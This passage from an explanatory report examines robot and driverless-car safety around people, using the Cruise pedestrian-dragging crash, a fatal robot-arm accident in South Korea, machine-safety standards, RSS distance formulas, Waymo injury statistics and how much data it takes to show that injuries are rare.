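Checking each person separately also ignores what people do to one another. With ten other people or vehicles nearby, 45 of the 55 possible pairs don't include the machine. A collision within any of those 45 pairs could push someone into the machine's path.

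### A driverless car and a thrown pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the lane of a car operated by Cruise, then a driverless-taxi subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her. Cruise (2024) released a technical investigation by the consultancy Exponent, and Koopman (2024) used it to reconstruct the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

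| Seconds from the car's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, when the car is about 6.5 metres from the point of contact |
| −0.25 | Car starts to brake |
| 0 | Car hits her at 30 km/h, then runs over her |
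| 1.78 | Car stops |
| 1.83 | Car moves again, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | Car stops for good after dragging her about 6 metres |

Exponent found that the car's planner compared the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian with its own path, but did not account for a possible collision between the two. Many general-sum games would have failed similarly, because they assume that everyone tries to avoid a collision, and the Nissan's driver did not brake.

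Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had requested braking the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before contact, which would have required an instant reaction. Exponent also concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own numbers, because the car was then roughly 23 metres from where it later hit her and needed less than a third of that distance to stop.

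A worst-case filter might have helped even without predicting the Nissan's collision. At its speed, the automated car needed a little over a second to stop, and in that time someone running at 3 metres per second covers about the width of a traffic lane. If the filter had guarded against the pedestrian running back, the car would probably have been slowing already. However, cars with such a filter would slow down for every pedestrian in the next lane.

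The dragging was easier to prevent. The car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and was programmed to pull over after one. The car was already in the correct lane, but an error in its map led it to look for another place to stop. Its cameras showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software did not track them.

Better sensing would have helped, but so would a simpler rule that the car stay still after contact with anything that might be a person until a human has checked. The software already treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a possible person in these situations, and Koopman notes that remote staff connected to the car within five seconds. The rule would leave more cars blocking traffic, already a source of conflict between Cruise and the city.

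### A death at a packing plant

In November 2023, a robot arm crushed a man to death at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong county, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs robots and had come to check the machine. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), a police official said that the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes and that a box the man was holding had probably triggered it. The official denied that the robot had mistaken the man for a box.

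The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* reported that sensor problems had delayed the test by two days. Police said the early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine, according to Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. These accounts date from the first days of the investigation, so the cause remains uncertain. But a technician carrying a box while checking a box-handling robot is easy to foresee, and a safe installation should allow for it.

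The case study *재해사례연구 기계분야* (roughly, "Accident case studies: machinery") describes a similar accident in South Korea in 2002. A worker went between two presses to check a sensor while a transfer robot was stopped, and the robot suddenly moved and killed him. The study recommends locking off the power, fencing in the robot, fitting a gate that stops the robot when opened, and leaving such checks to experienced staff. None of these precautions requires a model of what the person wants. When a sensor test needs the power on, a technician can run the robot slowly while holding a switch that stops it when released.

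| Event | Better payoff | Different strategy set | Better sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goseong death | No, if the robot could not detect a person | Only if the robot could also detect a person | Probably, if it stopped the robot when someone came near |
| San Francisco, first impact | Unlikely | Possibly, if the pedestrian could run back or be thrown | Possibly, with a much faster reaction |
| San Francisco, dragging | Yes, with a large penalty for moving after hitting a possible person | Yes, if it ruled out moving after such a collision | Yes, if it detected her under the car |

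### How machines are approved

Approval for an industrial robot starts with a risk assessment. The company installing it lists the ways the robot could hurt someone, estimates how severe and likely each injury is, adds safeguards, and assesses the remaining risk. Safeguards include fences, emergency stops, and the separation distances and contact limits described earlier.

Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats a robot arm as an incomplete machine because its danger depends on its tool, load and workplace. Part 2 covers the complete installation, including commissioning and maintenance, the kind of work the Goseong technician was doing. The Robot Report notes that Part 2 emphasises risk assessment.

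The standard also requires reliable hardware for safety functions such as stopping the arm. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists clearer requirements for these functions and new cybersecurity requirements among the main changes. According to IBF Solutions, the new edition divides robots into two classes. Very weak robots usually need only performance level b, while the others typically need level d. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety controls, allows an average of up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at level b and up to one per million hours at level d.

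ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many pallet robots. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch objects or help people walk. Many safety systems cut power to the motors in an emergency, which can make a two-legged humanoid robot fall on someone. A separate ISO project, 25785-1, deals with industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance.

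The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It requires an independent body to assess certain safety systems that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A safety filter that keeps learning while in use would probably fall under this rule. It is less clear how the rule applies to a neural network that stops changing after training.

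For cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, turns assumptions about other road users into minimum distances. A car following another should keep a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v is the following car's speed, w is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the response time. The formula assumes that the following car accelerates at no more than a before responding, then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than B. If both drive at 15 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the formula gives a minimum gap of 25.7 metres. If the car ahead hits a wall and stops instantly, the follower would need 39.75 metres.

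In effect, the formula solves an avoidance game against an adversary with limited braking. The standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how hard they may brake or accelerate, but leaves the numerical limits to the developer or regulator. In game terms, developers must specify the other players' strategy sets.

### Where a game solution counts as evidence

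An exactly solved avoidance game can help justify a separation distance in a risk assessment. An inspector can check the assumed walking speed, delay and braking rate one by one, and the company can measure the delay and braking on the installed machine. A learned adversary can also find dangerous situations worth testing on the real robot.

Learned filters are harder to justify as the only safeguard. Hu's best certificate covered 99.21% of encounters with a simulated adversary. In a warehouse with 1,000 crossings a day, the remaining 0.79% would allow almost eight failures a day if every crossing were that difficult. The failure rates in ISO 13849-1 measure how often the hardware fails dangerously, so a company would need separate evidence for the hardware and the filter.

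A Nash equilibrium is even weaker evidence of safety, because it assumes that people pursue the payoffs in the model. It can support the claim that a robot moves efficiently among people, but the robot needs a separate safeguard for people who behave differently. A robot that follows an admissible strategy also needs a separate safeguard if the payoff measures only task energy. No solution to a game can show that the camera will detect a worker or that the brakes will work.

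### What driverless-car injury data show

The largest body of injury data comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
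|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The expected numbers come from police reports and local traffic volumes. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves freeways out of the human figures. It also raises the expected number of injury crashes, assuming that police never hear about 32% of them. Without this correction, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

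Chance does not explain the difference either. With three serious crashes, an exact 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. The data are too sparse for a similar conclusion about deaths alone. American drivers are involved in roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would average only about three over the distance Waymo drove.

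The comparison also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo's cars compare with a careful, sober driver. It does not adjust for the time of day, and the cities it covers have little snow. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. Waymo does the analysis itself, although it publishes the data and the methods have passed peer review.

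The results also depend on companies reporting crashes honestly to the federal road safety regulator. Cruise's report on the San Francisco crash omitted the dragging. The company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

None of this is evidence for or against game-theoretic planning. Waymo's safety figures do not separate the effect of planning from that of sensors, maps or cautious driving rules, and the company does not say there whether its planner solves a game. Exponent's report describes a deep-learning system at Cruise that predicted other road users' paths for the planner, but most details of the planner are redacted.

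### How much experience would be enough

Rare dangerous actions are often missing from the data that engineers use to model people. Suppose workers in a warehouse regularly cross a robot's path, and in one of every 100,000 crossings a worker falls towards the robot. A log of 10,000 crossings has about a 90% chance of containing no such fall. The warehouse would need to log about 300,000 crossings to have a 95% chance of recording at least one, which would take 300 days at 1,000 crossings a day. Collecting 100 examples at that rate would take about 27 years.

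Some dangerous actions are also missing from logs for reasons other than rarity. A safety driver may intervene before the outcome is clear, and volunteers in an experiment usually know that someone is protecting them. Developers may also dismiss a possibility in advance. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect that the car should have tracked the pedestrian through the impact. Hajnorouzi and colleagues use a simulated driver partly because they can put it in situations that are rare in recordings.

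Showing that injuries are rare takes even more data. If injuries occur independently at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, this chance must be no more than 5%, so

T = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

To show that its robots injure fewer than one person per million hours, a company therefore needs about three million hours without an injury. For 100 robots working 16 hours a day, 350 days a year, that takes more than five years. If one injury occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours, or almost eight and a half years.

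The calculation also assumes that the robots, the workers and the building stay the same. If the company updates the software every month, each version runs for only about 47,000 hours. If no one is injured in that time, the data for that version alone can rule out only injury rates above about one per 16,000 hours.
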